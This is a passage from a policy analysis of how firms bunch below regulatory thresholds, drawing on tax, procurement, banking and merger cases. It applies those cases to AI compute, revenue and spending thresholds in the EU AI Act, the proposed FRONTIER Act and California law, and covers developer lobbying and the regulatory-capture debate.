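In Spain, a threshold for closer monitoring produced a similar response. The tax authority assigns companies with more than €6 million of annual revenue to a special unit that checks them more thoroughly. In *Under the Radar* (2018), Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez found that companies bunched just below this threshold. The bunching was stronger in industries where sales leave more of a paper trail, such as those that sell mainly to other businesses. The unit's extra powers are more effective when inspectors have invoices to compare, so companies in these industries have more reason to avoid it. Misreporting probably explains much of the bunching, because a company saves tax by under-reporting its sales but loses profit by giving up real ones.

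A Pakistani tax rule let researchers separate misreporting from production more directly. Most companies owed 35% of their profit or 0.5% of their turnover, whichever was greater. The two amounts are equal when profit is 1.43% of turnover. Companies above that point could lower their tax by inventing costs, but companies below it could not, because their tax depended only on turnover.

Waseem reports strong bunching at 1.43%. The bunching vanished when the government dropped the turnover tax in 2008. In 2010 the government set the tax at 1%, which moved the meeting point to 2.86%, and companies bunched there instead.

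The incentive to produce hardly changed at the meeting point, but the incentive to exaggerate costs disappeared. If companies had bunched only by changing how much they produced, a 1% change in the share of turnover left after tax would have had to change output by about 133%. No real industry is nearly that responsive, so false cost claims must have caused most of the bunching. The estimates imply that taxing turnover instead of profit reduced evasion by 60% to 70% of taxable profit. The estimate is only 10% to 15% with the 2010 rates, so the amount of misreporting is much less certain than the fact that it happened.

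### Splitting a company

Japan introduced a value-added tax in 1989, with a simplified and often cheaper scheme for companies with annual sales of up to 500 million yen. A large business could qualify by incorporating its divisions separately. In a 2009 article, *The Response of Firms to Eligibility Thresholds*, Kazuki Onji compared the sizes of Japanese corporations before and after the change and found that they clustered just below the limit afterward. The comparison with earlier sizes is convincing evidence that companies responded to the limit. It is less clear how many of the clustered corporations were parts of a larger business, since a company could also have stayed below the limit by selling less.

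French owners could also split a business with 50 employees into two companies with 25 each. Each company then had to keep separate accounts and show that it operated independently, which weakened the owner's control. Garicano and colleagues found the break at 50 employees even among companies that belonged to no group, so splitting could not have caused all of it. When they counted each group's subsidiaries as one company, the break became less pronounced, as one would expect if some owners had split their businesses.

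A rule that counts related companies as one removes much of the benefit of splitting a company to stay below a threshold, but only if the authorities can find out which companies are related. A few French rules applied to whole groups, mainly because courts had extended them, but most applied to each company separately.

### Moving activity to another date

Colombia bans most direct contracting, in which a public body picks a supplier without competition, during the four months before a presidential election. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that direct contracting fell by 95% during the ban, so officials largely obeyed it. But direct contracting rose by 209% in the two weeks before each ban, and the total over the whole election cycle did not detectably change. Small purchases, which the ban did not cover, increased by 18% while it was in force.

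Colombian buyers could also exceed a threshold after it had been applied. A contract needs an open tender if its estimated value is above a limit, but the law lets the buyer increase the contract by up to half after awarding it. Of the contracts bunched below the limit, 46.2% ended up above it, so buyers avoided an open tender for many contracts that were large enough to need one. Bunched contracts had an average of 3.5 bidders and a 4.6% discount from the estimated price, compared with 7.0 bidders and an 8.7% discount for contracts just above the limit. The smaller discounts cost the public about 84 billion pesos, or some $20 million, over about a decade.

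Banks have a similar opportunity when regulators measure their balance sheets on particular dates. The world's largest banks must hold extra capital, and the amount rises in steps with a score based on their size, complexity and links to other banks. Much of the score depends on year-end figures. Jared Berry, Akber Khan and Marcelo Rezende, economists at the US Federal Reserve, found in 2020 that the largest American banks lowered their scores in the fourth quarter, mainly by cutting back their derivatives contracts. Accountants call this window dressing. The reduction is real but temporary, so regulators can discourage this by using an average over the year.

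Smaller American banks faced size thresholds under the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. At $10 billion of assets, a bank had to run regular stress tests and accept a cap on its debit card fees. At $50 billion, a threshold Congress raised in 2018, it came under stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve. Christa Bouwman, Shuting Hu and Shane Johnson reported in 2018 that banks just below these thresholds had held back their growth after the Act. A bank can do this for years, but it loses business to competitors in the meantime. It may eventually do better to buy another bank and cross the threshold by a wide margin, so that the extra income covers the cost of the extra regulation.

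### When scrutiny disappears

Companies may also do things below a threshold that they would not have tried above it. US law requires companies to notify the antitrust authorities before completing a large merger, and in 2001 Congress raised the minimum size for most notifications to $50 million. Thomas Wollmann's 2019 article *Stealth Consolidation* compared the newly exempt mergers with larger ones that still required notice. Investigations of the exempt mergers fell almost to zero, although those that harmed competition were still illegal. Mergers between direct competitors then became more common in the exempt range than among the larger deals.

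The companies had changed what they did, so they had no need to hide or relabel anything. The authorities could still have challenged any of the mergers, but without notifications they were unlikely to hear of them in time. A company that made enough of these small mergers could come to dominate a local market without ever crossing the threshold.

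## Staying below or splitting up: compute, spending and capability lines for AI

A French company with 49 employees gained little by hiring a 50th, and it took on new costs if it did. An AI developer that stops at a compute threshold gives up much more, because extra training compute usually makes a model better. Whether developers would bunch below a takeover threshold depends on how the loss from selling a weaker model compares with the risk of losing the company.

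### The cost of stopping at the threshold

The following example is hypothetical, and its numbers do not describe any real company. Suppose a developer's profit from a new model is:

profit = *A* ln *C* − *kC*

- *C* is the training compute.
- *A* measures how much extra compute is worth to the company. If *A* is $10 billion, each doubling of compute adds *A* ln 2, or $6.9 billion, to its income.
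- *k* is the cost of one unit of compute, which stays constant.

Without a threshold, the company buys compute until another unit costs as much as it brings in. That happens at *C* = *A*/*k*, where the company spends *A*, or $10 billion, on compute.

Let this preferred amount be *x* times the threshold. A company that stops at the threshold gives up *A* ln *x* of income and saves *A*(1 − 1/*x*) on compute, so stopping costs it:

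*A*(ln *x* − 1 + 1/*x*)

The table compares this loss with the value of the whole company, here $500 billion. The last column gives the chance of a takeover at which the owners would do equally well by stopping or crossing, assuming they would lose everything in a takeover.

| Preferred compute ÷ threshold (*x*) | Loss from stopping | Break-even chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $0.04 billion | 0.01% |
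| 1.5 | $0.7 billion | 0.14% |
| 2 | $1.9 billion | 0.39% |
| 5 | $8.1 billion | 1.6% |

A developer that wants only 10% more compute than the threshold allows loses very little by stopping at the threshold, because the last units of compute earn barely more than they cost. Owners who thought that crossing carried a 1% chance of takeover would stop there if they wanted less than about 3.3 times the threshold. If the government compensated them for half of the company's value, the chance of takeover would have to be twice as high to deter the same developers.

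So even a small risk of takeover could cause a lot of bunching. A threshold that only brought reporting duties would cause it only among developers that wanted barely more compute than the threshold allowed. For a developer at *x* = 5, crossing is worth $8.1 billion, far more than safety reports cost.

### What the example leaves out

The example leaves out competitors. If a competitor crosses the threshold and the government does nothing, customers can switch to its better model, and the company that stopped may lose far more than the formula suggests. If all the leading developers stop at the same threshold, each loses less. Developers might therefore wait to see what happens to the first one that crosses, and then either all stay below or all follow.

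The example also treats preferred compute as fixed, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that the compute used to train AI models grew about fourfold every year from 2010. At that pace, a developer content with the threshold today would want four times as much compute in a year and 16 times as much in two years. If everything else in the example stayed the same, staying at the threshold would cost it nothing today, $6.4 billion after one year and $18.4 billion after two. A fixed threshold might therefore hold a developer back for a while, but the pressure to cross would keep growing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and could only raise them, so a developer close to the line would have some reason to wait.

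A developer that stays below a compute threshold can still build more capable models as training methods improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites research estimating that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. Over three years that is a factor of 16, so a developer that never exceeded 10^26 operations could train a model that would have needed 1.6 × 10^27 at the start. It would still be behind rivals that used more compute, though, because they would have the same methods.

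Heim and Koessler consider compute thresholds hard to circumvent, because a developer that cuts its compute generally gets a less capable and less risky model. They describe better algorithms as gradual progress rather than circumvention. Their argument is good if someone keeps the threshold up to date, but much weaker if the threshold stays the same for years.

### Have models clustered near existing lines?

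Two compute thresholds have been in force long enough to affect developers' plans. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

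The EU threshold does not seem to have deterred many developers. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. But the consequences of crossing it are much milder than a takeover. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer that crosses the threshold can avoid the fines by complying with the Act. Its willingness to cross is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to the threat of a takeover.

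Even a cluster of models just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations would be hard to interpret. The EU threshold dates from 2023 and reflects the technology of that time, so models of that generation would lie near it anyway. Developers also buy similar chips in large batches and train on them for a few months, which can give them similar compute totals even if they aren't considering the law. Some may be unable to get more chips.

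The figures are also imprecise. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. The companies' own numbers can be wrong too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept an error of up to 30% in a provider's estimate, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the line.

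Economists used millions of tax returns or hundreds of thousands of purchases to distinguish bunching from such coincidences. Only a few companies train models near 10^26 operations, so three models at 9 × 10^25 could be the result of three unrelated budget decisions. Chile's abolition of its purchasing cutoff was a natural experiment, but the end of the US order offers little to compare because few models, if any, had come close to 10^26 operations by January 2025. Internal documents in which a developer discussed the threshold would be better evidence than any count of models.

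### Which operations count

A developer gains less from splitting up its training if the law adds the parts back together. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long main run in which a model learns from a large body of data. Later stages typically used about 1% as much compute, and rarely more than 14%. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that these stages could improve a model by as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

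Legislators in Brussels and Washington chose to count the later stages of training as well as pre-training, which can decide whether a model is covered. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 14% afterwards, the total is 1.03 × 10^26, enough to cross a threshold of 10^26. Developers have since moved much more of their computing into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers, so a rule that counted only pre-training would now miss more of the total.

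The EU has the most detailed counting rules. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. In its view, everything that a provider does to a model after the start of pre-training, or has someone else do on its behalf, belongs to the same model. A developer that releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and later trains it further with 4 × 10^24 therefore has one model with 1.2 × 10^25. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total will cross the threshold, and it may learn this before training starts.

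Providers must also count some computing that improves a model indirectly. If a provider generates 100 private training examples with AI and keeps the best ten, it counts the computing for all 100. If it merges several models into one, it adds up the computing used to train each.

When providers count training compute toward the EU threshold, the European Commission lets them leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger "parent" model, they may also leave out the parent's training. A company could therefore use 5 × 10^25 operations to train a parent and a tenth of that to train a distilled model, which would fall below the threshold even though much of its ability came from a parent above it.

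The parent model is above the threshold, but the company might never put it on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. That power covers the distilled model in principle, but officials would first have to notice how capable it was.

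The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model does not mention synthetic data or distillation. If a model is trained on another model's outputs, its compute total would apparently include only its own training and any later modifications. The bill's emergency power partly closes this gap, because an order restricting a model also covers models trained in substantial part on its outputs, but only those developed after the company receives the order. A distilled model that already existed, and whose own total was below 10^26 operations, would probably remain available.

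State laws handle this problem differently. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, much as the FRONTIER Act does. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, went further by also treating a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. New York later amended the law to bring it closer to California's. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, and Rep. Trahan's office names both state laws as targets of that clause.

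All these rules depend on accurate reporting. French companies could under-report their workforce because hardly anyone else had the official figure. A developer that rents its chips would find it harder to lie, because the cloud company knows how many chips the developer used and for how long. Heim and Koessler list this kind of outside check among the advantages of compute thresholds. A developer that owns its data centres has no such supplier, so a government would need to inspect the developer's records itself.

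### Splitting the work between companies

Two unrelated companies might each do part of the training. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. This rule protects the many businesses that adapt an existing model at small cost, but it leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total of 1.15 × 10^25 is over the threshold, even though the original developer stopped below it and the second company used only 28% of the original amount.

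The gap is narrow with two companies because their total compute can't exceed about 1.33 × 10^25 operations. The Commission also treats the one-third figure as an indication and can judge a case differently. If the second company works on behalf of the first, their compute is added together. To decide who made the change, officials may look at who controls the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

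California's earlier bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed amount instead. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a covered model would have counted as a new one if it was fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. A fixed amount is easier to apply, because a company that modifies a model may not know how much compute went into the original. The EU's fallback in that situation is a third of the legal threshold.

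Splitting a developer into several legal entities does not change how much compute a model used. It could keep each entity below a revenue or spending threshold, so the FRONTIER Act adds the revenue and AI spending of a developer's affiliates to its own. Some Japanese business owners may have incorporated their divisions separately to qualify for a cheaper sales-tax scheme. They would have gained nothing under a rule like the Act's if the divisions counted as affiliates.

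But the bill's definition of an affiliate, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, two entities are affiliates if, "through an intermediary", one controls the other or a third party controls both. A court would probably reject the literal reading, because it would exempt the simplest corporate groups and catch only the more complicated ones. A developer with billions of dollars at stake might still argue for it.

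The bill doesn't define control either, so it is unclear whether an investor with 30% of the votes would be an affiliate. A draft statute by Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, is clearer on both points. It covers direct and indirect control, and it treats 25% or more of the voting interests as control. Some investors might hold 24% to stay below that threshold, so Ball's definition also covers anyone who otherwise has a controlling influence.

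### From a revenue test to a spending test

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors changed its financial thresholds after publishing a first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), in June 2026. The draft covered a developer only if it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, with its affiliates, had earned more than $50 million in the previous calendar year. A covered developer that had earned more than $500 million was a "large" frontier developer.

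A laboratory funded entirely by investors could therefore have trained the most powerful model in the world without qualifying as a frontier developer. This was realistic, because Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without a product on sale.

The July bill dropped the revenue requirement for the lowest tier and added spending tests for the higher ones. The table applies both versions to four imaginary developers that have each trained a model above 10^26 operations. All their revenue and spending falls in the last calendar year.

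| Revenue | AI development spending | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | Not covered | Frontier developer |
| None | $12 billion | Not covered | Frontier developer |
| $100 million | $2 billion | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| $600 million | $500 million | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer |

The spending test moves a developer with modest sales and a big budget into a higher tier. It does not affect a developer with no sales, because the two upper tiers also require revenue. A well-funded laboratory that chose to sell nothing could therefore spend any amount for years without having to publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor or register with the government.

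The new test is harder to game in other ways. A developer can't lower its total by changing how it books an expense, because the bill counts all amounts "paid or incurred", however they are booked. The bill also replaces the calendar-year total with one covering the preceding 36 months, recalculated at the start of every month. A developer that postponed a payment by a month would only delay crossing the threshold by a month, whereas banks measured at year-end could shrink their balance sheets beforehand and expand them again in January.

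The bill counts security and evaluation as AI development spending, which could encourage developers near the threshold to cut them. A developer that had spent $1.01 billion, $30 million of it on security and testing, could have stayed out of the large tier by halving that $30 million. The EU avoids this problem by leaving evaluations out of its compute count. Congress could do the same with spending, but companies would then have a reason to describe ordinary development work as testing.

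### Regulating the company instead of the model

The spending tiers are a step toward regulating companies rather than models. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the bill, praised this approach in a statement published by Rep. Obernolte's office, saying it would cover only a "handful of companies" and spare start-ups. His description fits the two upper tiers, but the lowest tier still depends only on a model's compute.

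A company-wide threshold covers activity that a per-model threshold misses. Neither the EU guidelines nor the FRONTIER Act adds together the compute of separate models that a developer trains and uses side by side. Ten specialised models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations each would use 5 × 10^26 in total, yet none would cross the American threshold. Their cost would count toward a spending threshold, as would the cost of a parent model that never leaves the company. To stay below that threshold, the developer would have to limit its whole research budget rather than one training run.

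The disadvantage is that a small company can also build something dangerous. At rental prices where $100 million buys about 5 × 10^25 operations, a run of 10^26 costs about $200 million, well below the $1 billion spending test. The cost of a given capability will also fall as chips and methods improve. A threshold based only on company spending would miss such a developer and might cover a large firm whose many AI products were harmless.

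A capability threshold would address the danger more directly, but the party being tested can influence the result.

Heim and Koessler recommend compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* does too. Heim and Koessler add that compute alone should generally not determine what a developer has to do. A law that took over every company above 10^26 operations would go against that advice and give developers a very strong reason to stop just short. The FRONTIER Act follows the advice more closely. A developer that crosses its compute threshold has to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. It could receive an emergency order only if the Secretary judges that its model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Most developers would probably accept these terms in return for a better model.

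The Sanders share levy would apply automatically above $200 million of yearly AI receipts. The largest developers earn billions and would have to give up most of their business to get below that line. The line could matter more to a start-up with $190 million of receipts and a value of $5 billion. Another $10 million or so of sales would cost its owners half the company, or $2.5 billion. They would have good reason to turn customers away or give away some of the service, and neither would make their models safer.

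## Lobbying to redefine the trigger

A start-up that turns customers away to stay below a revenue threshold loses income for as long as it does so. Persuading Congress to raise the threshold could be much cheaper. Lobbying can also help a developer that is already too far above the threshold to shrink below it.

### What a company can ask legislators to change

A company can try to change five parts of a trigger:

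- the quantity that the law measures, such as training compute, revenue or a dangerous capability
- the level at which the law applies
- the person or body that decides whether to act
- the procedure that must come before an order, such as notice, a hearing or an independent test
- the power of other authorities, such as state governments, to act on the same danger

Outsiders can easily notice a higher threshold, but changes to procedure attract less attention and can matter as much. A law might, for example, require a government test before each release but let the developer go ahead if the agency misses its deadline. If developers submit nine models and the agency has the staff to test only six in time, three can be released untested. A company could then weaken the law by lobbying against the agency's budget, without changing the threshold.

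A bill can also combine a broad definition with weak government powers. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would define frontier models by capability, so a developer could not avoid the definition just by using less compute. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to these models. But according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, they would not have to get approval before release or fix problems found in testing.

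### Silicon Valley Bank and the $50 billion line

The best-documented case of a company lobbying to move a threshold comes from banking. In a 2015 statement printed in a U.S. Congress hearing record, Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked senators to raise the $50 billion asset threshold above which the Dodd-Frank Act required stricter supervision. According to Fortune (2023), he argued that the threshold would raise costs for customers and limit the bank's lending, and that a bank that took deposits and lent to growing companies posed no systemic risk. Mother Jones (2023) put the cost of the lobbying that followed at half a million dollars.

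Becker was not the only credible critic of the threshold. At the same hearing, a representative of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, proposed raising it to $250 billion and giving regulators more discretion, according to SIFMA's *Senate Banking on the Regulatory Regime for Regional Banks*. In testimony to the House, Kini (2015) objected that the $50 billion figure did not rise as the economy grew, and contrasted it with the set of indicators that international regulators use. Together, these proposals would have changed the threshold's level, what it measured and who made the decision.

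Congress changed two of the three in 2018. It raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide whether to apply the stricter standards to banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Fed used this discretion to apply a milder set of rules starting at $100 billion. It had already raised its threshold for more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion.

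Silicon Valley Bank had just passed $50 billion when Congress acted. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and crossed the new $100 billion threshold in June 2021. Even then, several requirements had long transition periods, and the bank would not have faced its first supervisory stress test until 2024.

The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and on 10 March regulators closed the bank and put it into government receivership. To guarantee the remaining deposits, the government had to declare that the failure posed a systemic risk. Becker had told senators that his bank posed no such risk when it was lobbying against closer supervision.

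### The Fed's review and its critics

In an April 2023 review of the failure, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's directors and managers first, and then supervisors who underestimated the bank's problems and were slow to make it fix them. It also found that the rule changes after 2018 had lowered standards and encouraged less assertive supervision. The higher threshold for intensive supervision had by itself delayed closer scrutiny by at least three years.

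Fed staff estimated the effect of the weaker rules by applying the pre-2019 requirements to the bank's accounts. Under the older rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. It would also have had to subtract losses on some unsold securities from its capital, lowering the reported figure by $1.9 billion. Either result would have put pressure on the managers to act sooner.

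The Fed acknowledged a weakness in this comparison in a footnote. Some of the old requirements applied only to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, and the bank might have kept itself below those thresholds. It had about $212 billion in assets when it failed, so it might have needed only to limit its foreign business. Stricter rules could therefore have led the bank to avoid them instead of becoming safer.

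The Fed also conceded that tougher requirements might not have prevented the failure, in a passage quoted in RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). Americans for Prosperity's *AFPF’s Statement on the Federal Reserve’s SVB Report* accused the Fed of using its own lapses as an excuse to seek more power. The American Action Forum complained in *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* that the Fed had blamed the 2018 reform instead of inflation and its own interest rate rises. Randal Quarles, who had led the Fed's loosening of the rules, denied telling staff to lower standards, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses*.

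Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor who had voted for the 2019 changes, objected that one board member had produced the review and the others had not reviewed it before publication, as Central Banking reported in *Fed’s Bowman questions Barr’s bank failures report*. After becoming head of supervision, she commissioned a new review from an outside firm, Starling. In its initial findings in September 2026, Starling blamed risk aversion and scattered decision-making among supervisors, "not deregulation", according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*.

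The new findings are weaker evidence than their date suggests. Campbell (2026) noted in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that they reassess the conclusions of three earlier government reviews. Quarles had also done work for Starling, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. But the Fed's 2023 review could also have been biased, because Michael Barr, who led it, favoured stricter rules.

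The critics' point about supervision is well supported. After the bank became subject to stricter liquidity rules in July 2022, it repeatedly failed its own stress tests and switched to less cautious assumptions. Supervisors treated the shortfall as an operational matter, although it broke the rules. The bank might have behaved the same way under an earlier deadline. But supervisors told the 2023 reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. If so, part of the timidity that Starling describes came from the same policy as the looser rules.

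The weaker rules probably made the failure more likely, but nobody can say by how much. How much the bank's own lobbying helped pass the 2018 law is just as uncertain, since many other banks wanted it. The case does show that an exemption can quickly become outdated. The bank had about $50 billion in assets when Congress relaxed the rules, and it was four times as large less than five years later. A leading AI developer can quadruple in size in a year or two.

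### The proposals of June 2026

AI developers have drafted whole regulatory systems as well as asking for a different numerical threshold. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, and Anthropic published its own proposal eight days later. Neither proposal would let the government take ownership of a developer.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of "the most capable" models, with no figure given | Developers of models above 10^25 operations that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
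| Testing | A federal evaluation before public release | The developer's own tests, checked by an independent evaluator |
| Power to block | None | Several options, including bans on new releases and limits on models already in use |
| State laws | Congress overrides those on the same risks once a federal system is in place | Congress overrides them only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal |

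OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assigns evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI could recommend changes to a model, but the developer would decide whether to release it and would then have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed the legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. OpenAI also asks Congress to give CAISI more money and staff, which would make missed deadlines less likely.

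Khan (2026), in a critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that the order in which Congress enacted these measures would matter most. Congress could override state laws in a day, but there is no agreed way to measure some of the dangers that CAISI would test for, such as loss of control. If the override came first, California's law would stop applying before the federal system worked. OpenAI's text puts the federal framework first, but that framework could be enacted years before CAISI was ready.

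The same issue arose with the Great American AI Act, the first draft of the FRONTIER Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping override of state laws. For a developer worried about state control, such an override removes up to fifty possible sources of new restrictions at once.

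Anthropic (2026) set its compute threshold at a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure. A developer can also meet Anthropic's financial test through spending alone, so Anthropic's thresholds would cover a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing, which the Act's upper tiers would not. But a developer with $400 million of revenue and $900 million of research spending would be exempt, however capable its models were. Anthropic accepts that a capability threshold may become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train.

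The blocking power Anthropic proposes is also narrower than it first appears. One of the safeguards it offers legislators would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could intervene only if a developer had skipped or mishandled the required evaluations, or if the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe. This would protect companies from a hostile administration but make the choice of evaluator very important. Anthropic acknowledges that developers might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that the agency could rate evaluators and assign them at random.

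### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In California, an AI bill became much milder while its threshold stayed the same. SB 1047, introduced in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before training and keep the ability to shut the model down, and it would have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

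OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked the legislature to limit enforcement in cases where no harm had yet occurred, and after amendments it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out large and expensive models regardless of how people used them. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but has no general ban on releasing dangerous models.

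SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. Newsom's objection to size thresholds applied to that one as well, so he may have cared more about the consequences for companies above it. A developer that can soften those consequences has little reason to spend money on moving the threshold.

Other states followed the same pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while more modest ones that matched industry practice became law. This could reflect the companies' influence, or legislators may have been more willing to require measures that somebody had already tried.

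In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gives a different explanation for the company's caution at the time. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a fixed list of requirements would probably have missed the most important dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, then binding rules when the risks became clearer.

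### Lobbying and election spending

In federal disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending roughly $3 million on lobbying in 2025. The year before, OpenAI reported $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. The forms list the bills a company lobbied on, but the company does not have to disclose whether it supported or opposed them or what wording it wanted.

Much larger sums have gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws and favours a single national framework, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, so published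 figures understate the money on its side by an unknown amount.

Donors on both sides say they want a federal law, but they disagree about how strict it should be and what states should be allowed to do until Congress passes it. In June, Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's legislative proposals.

### The regulatory-capture argument

The June framework would let the government block a release. Amodei's November 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" proposed extending that power to risky training. Evaluators would work inside the laboratories, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

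Regulatory capture means that regulation comes to serve the companies it regulates at the public's expense. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Safety rules cost a large developer less, relative to its size, than they cost a challenger.
2. The large developers shape the rules, so the rules resemble what they already do.
3. The regulator depends on the same companies for expertise and access to models.
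4. The rules will therefore protect large developers from competition more than they protect the public.
5. The companies expect this, and it is why they ask for regulation.

Compliance has fixed costs. If testing and reporting cost $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. But under Anthropic's proposal, the second company would pay nothing unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research and development, and a company spending that much could afford another $20 million. Khan compares the requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches as it enters the top tier. How much they keep out competitors depends on the cost of compliance, and OpenAI has not said where the top tier would begin or who would pay.

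Delay could matter more than money. Suppose every American developer must wait 75 days before using a stronger model for research, and one developer has such a model 60 days before its closest rival. The leader could start using its model on day 75 and the rival on day 135, so the leader would keep its 60-day advantage. A competitor the law did not cover, such as a foreign one, would gain 75 days on every American developer.

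There is better evidence that companies influence the content of the rules. CSIS found that successful state bills mirrored industry practice, and OpenAI wants CAISI to develop some of its measurements with developers. Khan thinks the government could acquire the access and skills to run evaluations itself, which might be faster and more independent given that there are only about five leading laboratories. Khan also warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards can be influenced by whichever company knows the most about the technology.

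None of this shows that the public would be worse off. A test that stopped a dangerous release would be valuable even if a competitor lost some sales. Reaching the fourth step would require showing that the rules prevented little harm or that a less restrictive law could prevent as much.

Defenders of the companies reply that some companies have asked for rules that would bind them first. Anthropic, for example, would be among the few developers above the thresholds it proposed, and the government could block its most profitable products. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* nevertheless predicted that critics would accuse the company of wanting to lock in its dominance.

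The reply is weaker than it sounds, because a company can profit from a rule that costs it money if its rivals lose more. Asking for strict rules also carries little risk when Congress seems unlikely to pass them. And a developer may have a selfish reason to support rules that do not hurt its competitors, because accepting regulation could be a sensible way to avoid nationalisation.

### Telling self-interest from concern

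Anthropic's record shows why motives are hard to judge. In 2024 it asked California to limit enforcement before harm occurred, and in 2026 it asked Congress to create a power to block models in advance. Amodei attributes the change to better evidence of danger. But Anthropic also became one of the largest AI developers in those two years, so self-interest could also explain the change. The same two explanations could apply to OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 and its later support for mandatory testing without a veto.

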